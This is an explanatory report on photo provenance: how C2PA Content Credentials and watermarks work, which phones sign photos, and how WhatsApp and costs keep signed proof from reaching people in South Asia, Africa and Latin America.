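# Content provenance where signing phones, compatible apps and forensic help are scarce

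## How provenance marks work and what they need

Content provenance is evidence of where a photo, video or sound recording came from and how people changed it. Most of that evidence comes from signing and watermarking. Signing attaches a tamper-evident record to the file. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Watermarking hides a signal in the picture or sound itself. Interest in both has grown with generative AI, which lets anyone make a convincing picture of something that never happened. Both techniques rely on phones, apps and specialists, but in much of South Asia, Africa and Latin America, many people use cheap phones, share pictures through messaging apps and have few forensic experts to call on.

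A woman in such a place might photograph a collapsed bridge on a cheap phone and send the picture to her brother through a messaging app. The phone saves details such as the date and the phone model with the picture, but anyone can edit these with free software. The app then shrinks the picture to save data and discards the details. Her brother can rely on his trust in her, but the people he forwards the picture to have only the picture itself. To show them that it is real, he would need a signed record, a watermark, or an expert who can judge from the pixels alone.

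### Making a signed record

When a phone signs a photo, the signed record is called a manifest, known publicly as Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) divides a manifest into assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim, which gathers the assertions; and a signature over the claim. The standard defines 20 ready-made assertions and requires two of them in every manifest. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and the other, the hard binding, ties the manifest to one exact file.

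The hard binding is a hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives it too. For the bridge photo, the steps in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification run roughly like this:

1. The camera software writes its assertions: which device took the picture, a thumbnail, and the action "created". A field beside the action records how the content came about, for instance through a camera or an AI model.
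2. It computes a hash of the photo and stores that as the hard binding.
3. It lists every assertion in the claim, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the phone, and adds a certificate, in which an issuing authority confirms whose key it is.
5. It writes the whole manifest into the JPEG file.

An edited assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, editing the claim invalidates the signature, and editing the photo breaks the hard binding. The device or software signs the claim, not the person using it, so a witness can prove that a phone of a certain make took a picture without attaching a name to it. A publisher that wants to be named adds a separate identity assertion.

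### Checking it

The receiver's software, which the standard calls a validator, looks for a manifest in the file, verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones. It also traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it and checks whether that authority is on a trust list, which names the issuers whose signatures the validator recognizes.

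Anybody can generate a key, sign a file with it and write "taken by a camera" in the assertions, so validators need a list of signers to trust. C2PA runs its own trust list and a conformance programme, in which makers of cameras, apps and checking tools sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products meet the requirements. A phone maker outside that system can still produce mathematically valid signatures, but by default a validator will report the signer as untrusted. The specification recommends that validators let users add other issuers, so a national or regional list is possible, though somebody would have to run it and persuade people to install it.

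A mismatch in the hard binding is harder to interpret. When the file's hash differs from the one in the manifest, the validator rejects the record, but it cannot tell whether the edit was malicious or harmless, or whether the manifest belongs to a different file. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) that changing one bit is enough to cause a mismatch. An app that compresses the bridge photo changes millions of bits, so the photo would fail the check even if the app kept the manifest, unless the app also added a signed record of the compression.

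Signing certificates expire, and a signature remains valid afterwards only if a trusted time-stamp shows that it was made before the expiry. Getting a time-stamp normally means contacting a time-stamping service over the internet. If a phone is offline, C2PA lets someone add the time-stamp later, provided the certificate is still valid. If the photographer stays offline too long, or the software never adds the time-stamp, the record stops validating.

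That has already happened to better-equipped users. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot programme that validated in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard, tried the public checking tools and found problems worse than expiry. After Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid, a second conforming tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The standard makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons. The researchers also inserted a false GPS location into a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking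 the signature, because the phone leaves the location outside the hashed part of the file.

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, is less concerned and writes that recent versions have dealt with the problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure time-stamps (IPTC, 2026). The Maryland team has better evidence on the specific attacks, since it demonstrated them on working tools and found that version 2.4 addressed none of its concerns. The attacks exploit fixable weaknesses in the rules and software around the hashes and signatures, but do not break the hashes or signatures themselves.

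### Origin and truth

Even a flawless check would only partly answer the main question about the bridge. It would show that the pixels and the record are the same as when a particular key signed them, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) bases its whole argument on this distinction. If someone points a signing phone at a screen displaying an AI-generated bridge, the phone will correctly sign a photograph of a screen. It will also sign a photograph of a staged scene. *Content Credentials* are evidence of origin, and C2PA itself says that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true or accurate.

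Knowing a picture's origin is still useful. People often send a genuine picture of an old disaster with a caption claiming it is from today. A signed capture date immediately exposes this trick if the receiver looks at the date and the time-stamp is sound. The signature doesn't cover the caption, which is in the chat and not in the file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded in the manifest.

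How reliable the record is also depends on the device. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), found signing hard to secure on ordinary PCs because the owner can replace any program on the machine, including the one that writes the manifest. Modern phones are more secure because Android and iOS can detect tampering and isolate the signing software from other apps. That protection depends partly on hardware, which is one reason a phone's price matters.

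### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it needs no attached record. An encoder takes a picture and a short message, usually an identifier, and returns a picture that looks the same. A decoder takes a picture and tries to recover the message.

Fairoze and colleagues describe a very simple version. Each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Make each number even or odd according to the next bit of the message, and no number moves by more than one, which no eye will notice. Reading the message back only requires checking which numbers are odd. This mark dies the moment an app compresses the picture, because compression scrambles exactly those small differences. Practical systems therefore use neural networks that spread the message across the image in patterns that survive common changes. Formally, for a picture *x*, a message *m* and any change *T*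 from a set the designers chose, the scheme must satisfy

Decode(*T*(Encode(*x*, *m*))) = *m* with probability at least 1 − ε,

where ε is a small error rate. The set of changes deserves attention. A watermark that survives cropping and mild compression has made no promise about a picture that has gone through five chats and a screenshot.

Detection is also statistical, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a mark has 100 known bits. An unmarked photo matches about 50 of them by luck. If the detector requires 80 matches, fewer than one unmarked photo in a billion will pass. But if heavy compression causes each bit to be read correctly only 75% of the time, only about one marked photo in seven will pass. Lowering the threshold to 60 catches nearly all the marked photos, but also lets through about one unmarked photo in 35. Whoever sets the threshold has to trade missed marks against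 false detections, and more damage to the photo in transit makes that tradeoff worse.

Anyone can check a signature, because the public key doesn't help a forger. By contrast, Fairoze and colleagues found that all known industry watermarks let only trusted parties add or detect the mark, since a published detector helps attackers remove or fake it. They list three desirable properties: nobody can forge the mark, it survives ordinary handling, and anyone can check it. No existing scheme had all three. Signed records don't survive ordinary handling, and only trusted parties can check commercial watermarks. In practice, the receiver of a watermarked picture depends on the company that runs the detector, as with Google's SynthID.

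### Two protections

Either technique can serve two purposes. The first is proving that real media is real, which is what the woman with the bridge photo needs. Her phone has to add the mark when she takes the photo, and the mark is then evidence in her favour. The second is flagging media made by AI, which protects her brother from a fake bridge image. For this, the company behind the image generator has to add the mark, either as a manifest with the AI field filled in or as a watermark. According to the IPTC, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach Content Credentials to their AI-generated content.

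A missing mark does not show whether an image is real or fake. Most cameras do not sign their photos, so a real photo may have no capture signature, and open-source models need not add an AI mark, so a fake may not have one either. The IPTC states that C2PA does not detect deepfakes, because the checking software reads what the creator or publisher put in the file and does not test whether the content is AI-generated.

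The two purposes also face different threats. An honest photographer who wants her mark to survive mostly has to worry about accidental loss through compression, screenshots or an old app, while a forger who wants an AI mark gone will work to remove it. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to get past even the best current versions of signing, watermarking and fingerprinting. They also describe an attack that uses an AI mark to discredit a genuine photo. Someone makes a trivial change to the photo in an AI editor, the editor correctly marks the result as AI-modified, and a crude checker then labels a real event synthetic. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the bridge photo could use that label to do so, and would benefit from the liar's dividend, the advantage of being able to call real evidence fake.

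Geography also affects the two purposes differently. Proving that real media is real depends on the photographer's phone. An AI mark depends on the generator, which may run in a data centre on another continent, so someone with an old phone receives the same marked file as someone with a new one. The mark may still be lost along the way, or the recipient may be unable to read it.

### Four links

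Protection of either kind depends on a chain.

The device or generator has to add a mark. Signing started with expensive equipment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, as the first consumer camera to do it. Young and colleagues expect checks on most files to find nothing usable until C2PA is more common.

**The app** has to keep the mark. According to C2PA's guidance for implementers, platforms routinely remove or corrupt manifests when they change a picture's resolution or quality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also lists screenshots and most upload paths as causes. A watermark can survive some of this, and can carry an identifier that lets a checker find a stored copy of the lost manifest.

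The receiver has to be able to read the provenance record. According to the IPTC, software does not show Content Credentials by default. People can see them by installing a browser plug-in or visiting one of the few sites that display a small "cr" pin. LinkedIn is one such site, but it strips the record from the image it displays, so a user who saves the picture and checks it elsewhere finds no credentials.

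When content has no mark, people need access to an expert, who may use detection software but can't be replaced by it. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors are about 95% accurate on images from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and cite research that found off-the-shelf detectors had below 70% precision on hard test sets. They describe detectors as useful to forensic specialists who know how these tools fail. They also note that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining errors do more damage.

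The first three links multiply, and the result can be surprisingly small. Every number in this table is invented.

| Invented figures | Well-equipped setting | Poorly equipped setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photos signed at capture | 60% | 5% |
| Photos that keep the record in transit | 50% | 10% |
| Receivers who can read the record | 40% | 20% |
| Photos that arrive with readable proof | 12% | 0.1% |

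The two settings differ by factors of 12, 5 and 2 in the individual rows, which multiply to a factor of 120. Fixing one link in the poorly equipped setting does little. The share of photos arriving with readable proof would rise from 0.1% to 2% if every phone signed its photos, to 1% if the apps kept every record, or to 0.5% if every receiver could read the records. Fixing phones and apps together would raise it to 20%. Of every 1,000 photos, 880 arrive without readable proof in the well-equipped setting and 999 in the other, which probably also has fewer experts. Most of those photos will never matter to anybody, but the ones that do will need an expert to check them.

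The multiplication assumes that the links are independent, so that a signed photo is no more likely than any other to pass through an app that keeps the record or to reach someone who can read it. That is probably wrong, because people with new phones tend to know other people with new phones. If half of the signed photos in the poorly equipped setting keep their record, and 60% of the people who receive those can read it, the result is 1.5%, fifteen times the independent figure. The most it could reach is 5%, the share of photos that are signed at all. The extra protection would go to people who already had better equipment, so the average would rise while most people's chances stayed near zero.

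Dependence between the links can also lower the figure. An activist who fears that her phone's record will lead the police to her may turn signing off or choose an app because it strips all metadata, and her photos may be the ones that most need proof. Whether an app keeps the manifest is also hardly random. If nearly everyone in a country shares pictures through one app that discards manifests, the middle figure is close to zero there, however many phones sign.

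## Which phones can sign a photo

Very few phones sign photos. Google's Pixel 10 is the clearest exception, and its camera app has automatically signed every JPEG photo since the phone came out in 2025. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) is Google's own description of the design.

### How the Pixel 10 does it

A signature means little if a forger can copy the key that made it. The Pixel generates its signing keys inside a separate security chip, the Titan M2, and keeps them there. The chip has an international security certification for resisting attempts to extract or tamper with the keys.

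A well-hidden key could still sign a fake if the wrong program used it. So before Google issues a certificate for a key, it requires evidence about the phone, which Android calls key attestation. The evidence covers the hardware and each stage of start-up, so it would reveal altered system software. Google uses it to check whether the key was created inside the security chip, whether the device is a genuine physical phone, whether it started an approved version of Android, how recent its security patches are, and which app requested the key.

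A forger might write an app that tries to sign AI-generated pictures as camera photos. Google would refuse to issue the app a certificate because its developer signature differs from that of Google's camera app. Modifying Android to disguise the app should also fail, because the phone would no longer pass as one running approved software. Copying the camera app to a laptop wouldn't work either, because the laptop lacks the hardware needed to prove which app and operating system are running.

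Each certificate signs exactly one photo. If a phone used the same key for all its photos, anyone could match them. An activist who posted family pictures under her own name and a picture of a police beating anonymously could be identified, because both files would contain the same public key. Google issues the certificates without asking for a user account, and its policy is not to log IP addresses that could connect a certificate to a person. Separate keys stop outsiders from matching photos this way, but protection against Google depends partly on Google following its policy.

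Signing also has to work offline. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a device can collect certificates in advance and renew them once it reconnects. With one certificate per photo, a photographer who spends weeks without a signal presumably needs a large stock. The Pixel signs the time of each photo using a secure clock that the owner can't change and that synchronises while the phone is online. The clock keeps running offline, but only while the phone has power. That limitation matters more in a town where the electricity and the mobile network fail together than in Google's example of a hiker at a waterfall.

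The Pixel Camera app signs the photos it takes. A picture taken with another app's built-in camera gets no credentials unless that app signs too. If the owner edits a signed JPEG in Google Photos, the app adds the edit to the photo's credentials, whether or not the edit used AI.

### What Assurance Level 2 means

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, a guide from an industry group that promotes the standard, describes two assurance levels for signing products. A higher level means more confidence that the product signs only what its maker intended. Level 2 is stricter than Level 1 and requires hardware-backed key storage and fresh evidence from the device, such as the Pixel's attestation. The level goes into the signing certificate, so a checking tool can read it from the photo.

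The Pixel 10's camera app reached C2PA's Level 2, currently the highest. In September 2025 Google wrote that Android was the only mobile platform whose apps could reach it, and only on phones with the right chip features. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product, but the certificate for a particular copy can have a lower one. The same camera app could therefore earn Level 2 on an expensive phone and Level 1 on a cheap one. Even Level 2 has the weaknesses that led Golaszewski and colleagues to advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses.

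### What other makers sign

Apple took a different approach with Reference Image, which it announced in September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max (Apple, 2026). The owner has to turn the feature on and take the photo in a special mode. TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026) reports that the camera sensor then restarts in a dedicated mode and signs the pixel data immediately after capture. Apple's servers turn the signed data into a reference image that nobody can alter. It appears beside the ordinary photo, so a viewer can compare the two to see whether anyone has edited the photo.

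Signing at the sensor is arguably stronger than signing in an app, because less software handles the picture before the signature. But somebody who sees a bridge collapse is unlikely to have the mode switched on already. The phone has to reach Apple's servers before the reference image exists, and raw sensor data is usually much larger than a finished photo, so a slow or expensive connection is probably a problem. Apple has announced viewing tools only for its own operating systems, which doesn't help a recipient with an Android phone. At launch, people in China could not use the feature, and people in the EU could view reference images but not capture them.

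Apple signs the finished image itself, so a receiver has to trust Apple rather than an issuer on C2PA's trust list. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers objected that someone could still photograph a screen and that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Any camera that signs photos can be pointed at a screen. Anonymity on Google's Pixel also depends on the company's servers, but less so, because the phone signs the photo and the servers only issue certificates.

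From early 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 attached Content Credentials to pictures that the owner had edited with Samsung's AI tools, but left ordinary photos unsigned. PetaPixel's *Samsung's Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It's AI's Fault* (2025) called this approach incomplete. Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025) adds that the edit history was visible only in Samsung's Gallery app, and that other Galaxy phones would get the feature with Samsung's One UI 7 software. PhoneArena later reported that the feature was spreading more widely through the Gallery app. Newer Galaxy phones may sign more photos, but the S25 shows that phones can differ in which photos they sign even when their makers advertise C2PA support.

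A phone that signs only AI edits can be worse for a witness than one that signs nothing. If the woman who photographed the bridge owned a Galaxy S25, her untouched picture would have no proof of origin. Erasing a smudge with the AI tool would then add a signed record of AI editing, which an attacker might add on purpose to discredit the photo.

Xiaomi and Transsion, the Chinese company behind Tecno, Infinix and itel, don't appear to have advertised default signing on their cheaper phones. This is only weak evidence that the phones lack it, since a maker could add it quietly, but companies tend to advertise features like this. More expensive phones have had a possible route to signing for some time. Truepic, which sells signing software, says it worked with the chip maker Qualcomm to build secure photo signing into the Snapdragon 8 line, which powers many top-end Android phones. The phone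 maker still has to connect the chip's signing feature to the camera app.

| Phones | Ordinary photos | AI edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Pixel 10 range | Signs every JPEG from the built-in camera app | Google Photos adds a record |
| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Signs only in Reference mode, which the owner must turn on | SynthID watermark on most edited images, due in late 2026 |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 | No signature at launch | Gallery adds a record |
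| Other Galaxy phones with the Gallery update | No known signing | Gallery adds a record |
| Cheaper Xiaomi phones | No known signing | Unclear |
| Tecno, Infinix and itel | No known signing | Unclear |

### The phones people own

In Africa the last row matters most. *Africa's most popular phones have a tracking problem* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes Tecno, Infinix and itel as the continent's most popular phones. It reports that researchers decrypted the data these phones quietly send to their manufacturer and found location, apps and camera activity. This matters for signing because a phone maker that issues certificates learns that a particular phone is about to sign photos, unless it designs the system not to. Google built its certificate system to avoid learning this. A witness whose phone already reports camera activity would have less reason to believe a similar promise from its maker,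 and might reasonably prefer an unsigned photo.

In much of South Asia and Latin America, shops sell phones that can sign photos. Apple named India, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico among the more than 65 countries and regions where the iPhone 18 Pro first went on sale. That partial list included no African country. Price is the bigger obstacle. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 in the United States, and taxes often make iPhones more expensive in India and Brazil. Even at the US price, the phone would take six months' income for someone earning $200 a month, compared with about a week's income for someone earning $5,000.

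Many people upgrade by buying an older phone second-hand, but this doesn't yet get them one that signs photos. An older iPhone can't gain Reference Image through a software update because the feature depends on a new sensor. Used Pixel 10s may be the first large supply of affordable phones that sign photos, once their first owners replace them.

Sales figures would also overstate how many photos end up signed, because not every phone signs by default. Take an invented country where one phone in 100 is a Pixel 10 and five in 100 are iPhone 18 Pros, which would be an unusually rich mix. Suppose everyone takes the same number of photos with the built-in camera, and iPhone owners use Reference mode for one photo in 50. The Pixels, which sign by default, would sign 1% of the country's photos, and the iPhones, though five times as common, would sign 0.1%. By the same logic, Transsion could do more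 for African witnesses by turning on signing by default across its brands than makers of expensive phones could by offering an optional mode.

### Whether cheap phones will catch up

Phone features usually reach cheaper models over time, as fingerprint readers and multiple cameras did, so photo signing may too. The C2PA standard has no licence fee, and a company can implement it without joining the coalition. Samsung's rollout also shows that a maker can add Content Credentials to phones people already own, but that rollout concerned AI edits. A record that a picture contains AI needs less protection than a record that it came from a camera, because few people gain by falsely labelling their own work as AI.

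A phone maker needs more than free software to sign photos. DigiCert (2026), a company that issues digital certificates, compares C2PA's conformance programme to product certification. A maker can't get a trusted certificate until its product passes, and it has to document how the product generates keys, where it stores them and how it prevents abuse. A large phone company can afford that once per product, but the running costs are harder to judge because each certificate authority sets its own fees, which can vary with the assurance level.

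The certificate company SSL.com, on its page *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, offers one free Level 1 certificate for a year and 2,500 trusted time-stamps to applicants that have already passed the conformance programme. Level 2 certificates and certificates for devices such as phones are part of an enterprise plan with no published price. The free time-stamps would last one person a year at about seven photos a day. A million phone owners taking five photos a day would need about 1.8 billion time-stamps a year.

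Whether signing is affordable depends on the price per photo. At an invented price of a hundredth of a cent for the certificate and time-stamp together, signing would cost about 18 cents per phone per year. At one cent per photo it would cost about $18, which would be hard to absorb on a cheap phone. Google avoids paying anyone per photo by running its own certificate authority and letting the phone make its own time-stamps. Transsion or Xiaomi could build something similar, but they would need engineers, secure servers and a place on the trust list.

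A maker could save money by giving each phone one certificate for all its pictures. It would then need a million certificates a year instead of 1.8 billion, but anyone could link all the photos from one phone, which would harm the people who most need anonymity. Changing the certificate every week or every hundred photos would be a compromise, although pictures signed with the same certificate could still be linked.

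The other cost is hardware. Phone makers rarely publish what a security chip adds to the price of a handset, and Google doesn't say how cheap a phone could be and still reach Level 2. Updates may matter as much as the chip. Lynch and Hanna write that the security of any claim depends on the app and the operating system having current patches, and Google can see how old the patches are before it issues a certificate. Cheap Android phones generally get security updates for fewer years, so one could meet the Level 2 requirements when new and become hard to trust while its owner is still using it.

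Even if makers adopted signing quickly, most people would not have a phone that signs photos for years, because older phones would stay in use. If the share of new phones that sign rose steadily from zero to 100% over ten years, and everyone replaced their phone after six, then after five years half of new phones would sign but only about a fifth of phones in use. The share in use would trail the share on sale by about three years, half the life of a phone. Owners of cheap phones would wait longer if signing reached those models later or if they kept their phones longer. These figures are invented, but the delay doesn't depend on them much.

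### Signing without strong hardware

An app could avoid that wait by signing photos on the phones people already have. Truepic sells a kit that lets Android and iOS apps sign photos, and election observers in Venezuela have tried such apps. Whether these signatures are good enough depends on what they have to withstand.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft are sceptical of signing on devices that lack protected hardware, and conclude that high-confidence results aren't feasible from a conventional offline camera or recorder. To make its records trustworthy, such a device needs a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that holds keys and runs sensitive code in isolation from the rest of the system. They also argue that a hostile program may be able to use a key on the device even if the hardware prevents copying, and that a perfectly protected signing routine will still sign false information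 supplied by another program. They therefore want the path from the sensor to the signing code protected as well.

Young and colleagues call the problem relatively tractable on modern phones because these phones can detect tampering, but they expect reliability to differ widely between platforms.

SSL.com normally issues one certificate per product. If the developer puts that certificate's private key into every copy of the app, a forger who extracts it from one copy can sign anything in the app's name. The issuer would then have to revoke the certificate, which could cast doubt on every genuine photo the app had signed. Keeping the key on a server makes forgery harder, but then the phone can't sign without a connection. Giving each phone its own key solves both problems but brings back the cost of issuing certificates to devices.

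Software signing on an intact phone is probably good enough for everyday disagreements. The bridge photographer's relatives, or a local editor who can also call two other witnesses, would learn roughly when an app signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. The signature is much weaker evidence against an opponent with money and a reason to dispute the photo. A ministry, for example, could reply that someone who controlled the phone could have signed anything, and an honest expert would have to agree that this was possible. A Level 2 signature would make that objection much harder to defend.

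Viewers may never see signatures made at a low security level. Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results and avoid encouraging too much trust in photos signed at a low level. They expect platforms to differ, with some perhaps choosing not to display low-level records. If many did so, a photo signed on a cheap phone could look the same to viewers as an unsigned one. The recommendation is reasonable, since a flood of unreliable records would discredit the reliable ones, but it would mainly disadvantage people with cheap phones.

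The same study argues against leaving those people out. It recommends making secure on-device signing broadly accessible, including in areas with intermittent or interrupted internet, and notes that many high-risk situations rule out online signing services. It also urges the industry to find ways to keep people from discrediting genuine media that has no provenance. Together, the two recommendations seem to support showing a Level 1 record in checkers with its level plainly stated, rather than hiding it. Viewers would still have to work out what the level means, and Young and colleagues note that there is no guidance yet on how to display it.

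### California's duty on phone makers

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended, might bring signing to cheaper phones. Young and colleagues summarise it as a series of duties that start at different times. Since August 2026, companies that provide AI generators have had to put hidden marks in their systems' output and offer a free public tool that detects them. From January 2027, large online platforms must, where technically feasible, keep provenance data that follows widely adopted standards and show users whether it indicates that AI or a camera made the content.

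From 1 January 2028, makers of devices that record photos, audio or video must give users the option to include certain provenance data in their recordings as a hidden disclosure. The rule applies to devices produced for sale in California from that date, including cheaper phones, but not to phones already in use.

The law does not directly apply to phones made for sale in Lagos or Lima, and its indirect effect would depend on who makes them. Samsung and Motorola sell cheap phones in both the United States and Latin America, and Samsung is also a familiar brand in India and much of Africa. Once either company has built the feature for a cheap American model, adding it to a similar model elsewhere should cost less, particularly if the two share a chip and a camera app. But nothing would require the company to add it, and a company that pays for every certificate has a reason not to. Apple's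 launch shows that a maker can offer a camera feature in one market and withhold it in another.

Xiaomi and Transsion have no official phone business in the United States, so the California requirement gives them little reason to act. Their customers would benefit only if chip makers made signing standard or another government passed a similar law. India and Brazil have large enough phone markets that makers would probably take a rule in either country seriously.

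Even where phones change, the law might not lead them to sign photos as the Pixel 10 does. Young and colleagues warn that a duty to use "widely adopted specifications" could spread insecure metadata, such as the ordinary date and camera details. Nearly every phone already adds those details, so including them costs a phone maker almost nothing. If regulators accepted that as compliance, the owner of a $100 phone could have a legally sufficient provenance record in 2028 and still be unable to prove that her photo was real.

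## What WhatsApp does to credentials and watermarks

A signature helps only if it reaches the person looking at the photo. In much of South Asia, Africa and Latin America, people will probably send the photo over WhatsApp, which normally removes the signature before the photo leaves the sender's phone.

WhatsApp has more users than any other messaging app. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) reports about three billion accounts, found by generating phone numbers and checking which were registered. By common estimates, India has more than 500 million users, the most of any country, and Brazil has more than 100 million. WhatsApp is also the usual messaging app in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa.

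Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech*, attribute WhatsApp's popularity to its ease of use, its support for different makes of phone and mobile plans that don't charge for the data it uses. Much of the news on WhatsApp moves through small circles of people who trust each other, so a picture usually comes from someone the receiver knows, even if that person doesn't know who took it. On those plans, receiving the picture is free, but checking its provenance on a website that reads Content Credentials uses paid data.

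### One photo's trip through the app

Suppose the woman who photographed the collapsed bridge owns a Pixel 10. Her camera app has saved a JPEG of about 4 MB with a signed manifest inside. She sends the photo from her gallery to the family chat.

WhatsApp decodes the JPEG into pixels and, at standard quality, shrinks the image to roughly 1,600 pixels on the longer side. A picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels goes from 12 million pixels to about 1.9 million. The app then compresses the result into a new JPEG of perhaps 200 KB. It doesn't copy the manifest, which was stored separately from the picture data in the original file.

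All of this has to happen on her phone, because WhatsApp encrypts each message so that only the sender's and receiver's phones can read it, and the company's servers therefore can't resize the picture. The record is already gone when her phone encrypts the small file and uploads it. Her brother's phone downloads and decrypts the file, so he gets exactly the bytes her app sent.

When he forwards the picture, he sends the small version. If someone further along saves it and sends it as a new photo, the app may compress it again. The only signed copy is still on his sister's phone, and people three groups away don't know about her.

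According to Northeastern University, WhatsApp marks much-forwarded messages with a double arrow and lets people forward them to only one chat at a time. The arrow shows that an encrypted app can keep some history with a message and display it to the receiver, though it doesn't indicate who took a picture or how.

Shrinking the photo also affects watermarks, because each new pixel blends about six old ones. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), OpenAI pairs its manifests with Google's SynthID watermark, but anyone relying on either still has to test whether it survives a messaging app.

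### Why keeping the manifest wouldn't be enough

WhatsApp could copy the manifest into the small file, but the manifest's hash matches only the 4 MB original, so her brother's checker would reject it. A manifest that fails the check could do more harm than a missing one, because a viewer might take the failure as a sign of tampering.

A checker can use a watermark or an image fingerprint to recover a stored copy of the manifest. In the sequence that Young and colleagues set out, the checker then compares the file's hash with the one in that manifest, and a photo from a WhatsApp chat would fail this comparison too. The checker could then report that the picture appears to derive from a signed one, but not that it is unchanged.

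For the photo to pass, WhatsApp would have to act as an editor under the C2PA standard. It would verify the phone's manifest before compressing the picture, then write and sign a new manifest that contains the old one, lists the resizing, and includes a hash of the smaller file. The brother's phone could then check WhatsApp's signature and find the original manifest inside the new one. He would have to trust that WhatsApp's software on the sender's phone shrank the signed photo and didn't swap it for another.

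WhatsApp would have to sign pictures on the phone, because its servers can't see them, and that takes a well-protected key. But only people who send signed photos would need one, and most of them currently have phones with suitable hardware. A manifest with its certificates can take up tens of kilobytes, which is noticeable next to a 200 KB picture but small compared with sending the original.

The woman already has a simpler option, which is to attach the photo as a document. WhatsApp then sends the file unchanged, so the manifest stays inside and the hash matches.

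### What tests have found

*Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), from Amnesty International's Citizen Evidence Lab, recommended that human rights investigators send photos as documents. The lab found that photos sent this way kept their metadata, while photos sent from the gallery lost most of it, on desktop computers, iPhones and Android phones. Photos sent as documents appeared in the chat without a preview and used more data. More recently, GoWin Tools, a maker of image software, reported the same result from its own test. It is a weak source, but nothing credible contradicts its finding.

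*Authentication and integrity of smartphone videos through multimedia container structure analysis* (2024) used 504 clips that had passed through WhatsApp. Each messaging app and social network in the study wrote its own structure into the files. An analyst may therefore be able to tell that a clip went through WhatsApp, but the original structure, which could have pointed to a camera, is lost. The study used a 2019 version of the app, so its details may be out of date.

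Evidence on Telegram is weaker. Vantre's *Photo Privacy*, a guide from a company with a metadata-removal app, reports that Telegram usually strips metadata from pictures sent as photos. StripEXIF's *Does WhatsApp Remove EXIF Data?* says Telegram does this inconsistently and advises people to assume that the metadata stays in. Both say that pictures sent as files keep all their metadata. StripEXIF also warns that WhatsApp doesn't always strip metadata from ordinary photos, so people shouldn't rely on it to hide their location.

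These tests mainly covered ordinary metadata, such as date and location, rather than C2PA manifests. The results for WhatsApp should also apply to manifests, because an app that builds a new file loses anything it doesn't deliberately copy. Extending the results for Telegram photos to manifests is a guess. A newsroom with one Pixel 10 could test both apps in ten minutes, but would have to repeat the test whenever the apps changed.

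| How the photo travels | What happens to the file | The manifest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp, as a photo | New, smaller file | Lost |
| WhatsApp, as a document | Unchanged | Should survive |
| WhatsApp, in a company's message template | Unchanged, according to Adobe | Survives, according to Adobe |
| Telegram, as a photo | Compressed, as a rule | Probably lost |
| Telegram, as a file | Unchanged | Should survive |

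Images sent through company message templates may keep their credentials. Adobe sells marketing software that can send WhatsApp messages to customers. Its help page *C2PA metadata* tells companies to add the image to a message template in their Meta business account, and says the customer can download it with its C2PA data intact. This is Adobe's description of its own product, but it is plausible because the company uploads a finished file and no phone shrinks it on the way. If Adobe is right, WhatsApp can already deliver a signed picture inside an ordinary-looking message. A shoe shop's AI-generated advert would keep its record, but the bridge photo would lose its own unless the photographer knew to send it as a document.

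### Why apps strip metadata

Apps have good reasons to discard this information. Ordinary photo metadata can include where and when a photo was taken and details of the phone. Citizen Evidence Lab wants investigators to receive all of it, but warns that these details together can expose who took the picture. The location can also reveal a home address, which most people don't want to share when they send a photo of their child to a group of 200.

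The other reason is the cost of data. In an invented but plausible example, someone who receives 20 photos a day would download 2.4 GB a month if each were a 4 MB original, and 120 MB if each were a 200 KB copy. At a dollar per gigabyte, that is $2.40 or 12 cents. The larger bill would be more than 1% of income for a person earning $200 a month, spent mostly on photos that nobody will need to verify. On a plan with free WhatsApp data, the phone company would carry the extra traffic and might stop offering the plan.

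Saving data explains why apps compress pictures, but they could still add a new signed record to the compressed copy. Privacy is a stronger reason to remove credentials, particularly if a phone reuses its certificates, because everyone in a group could then link the owner's photos to each other.

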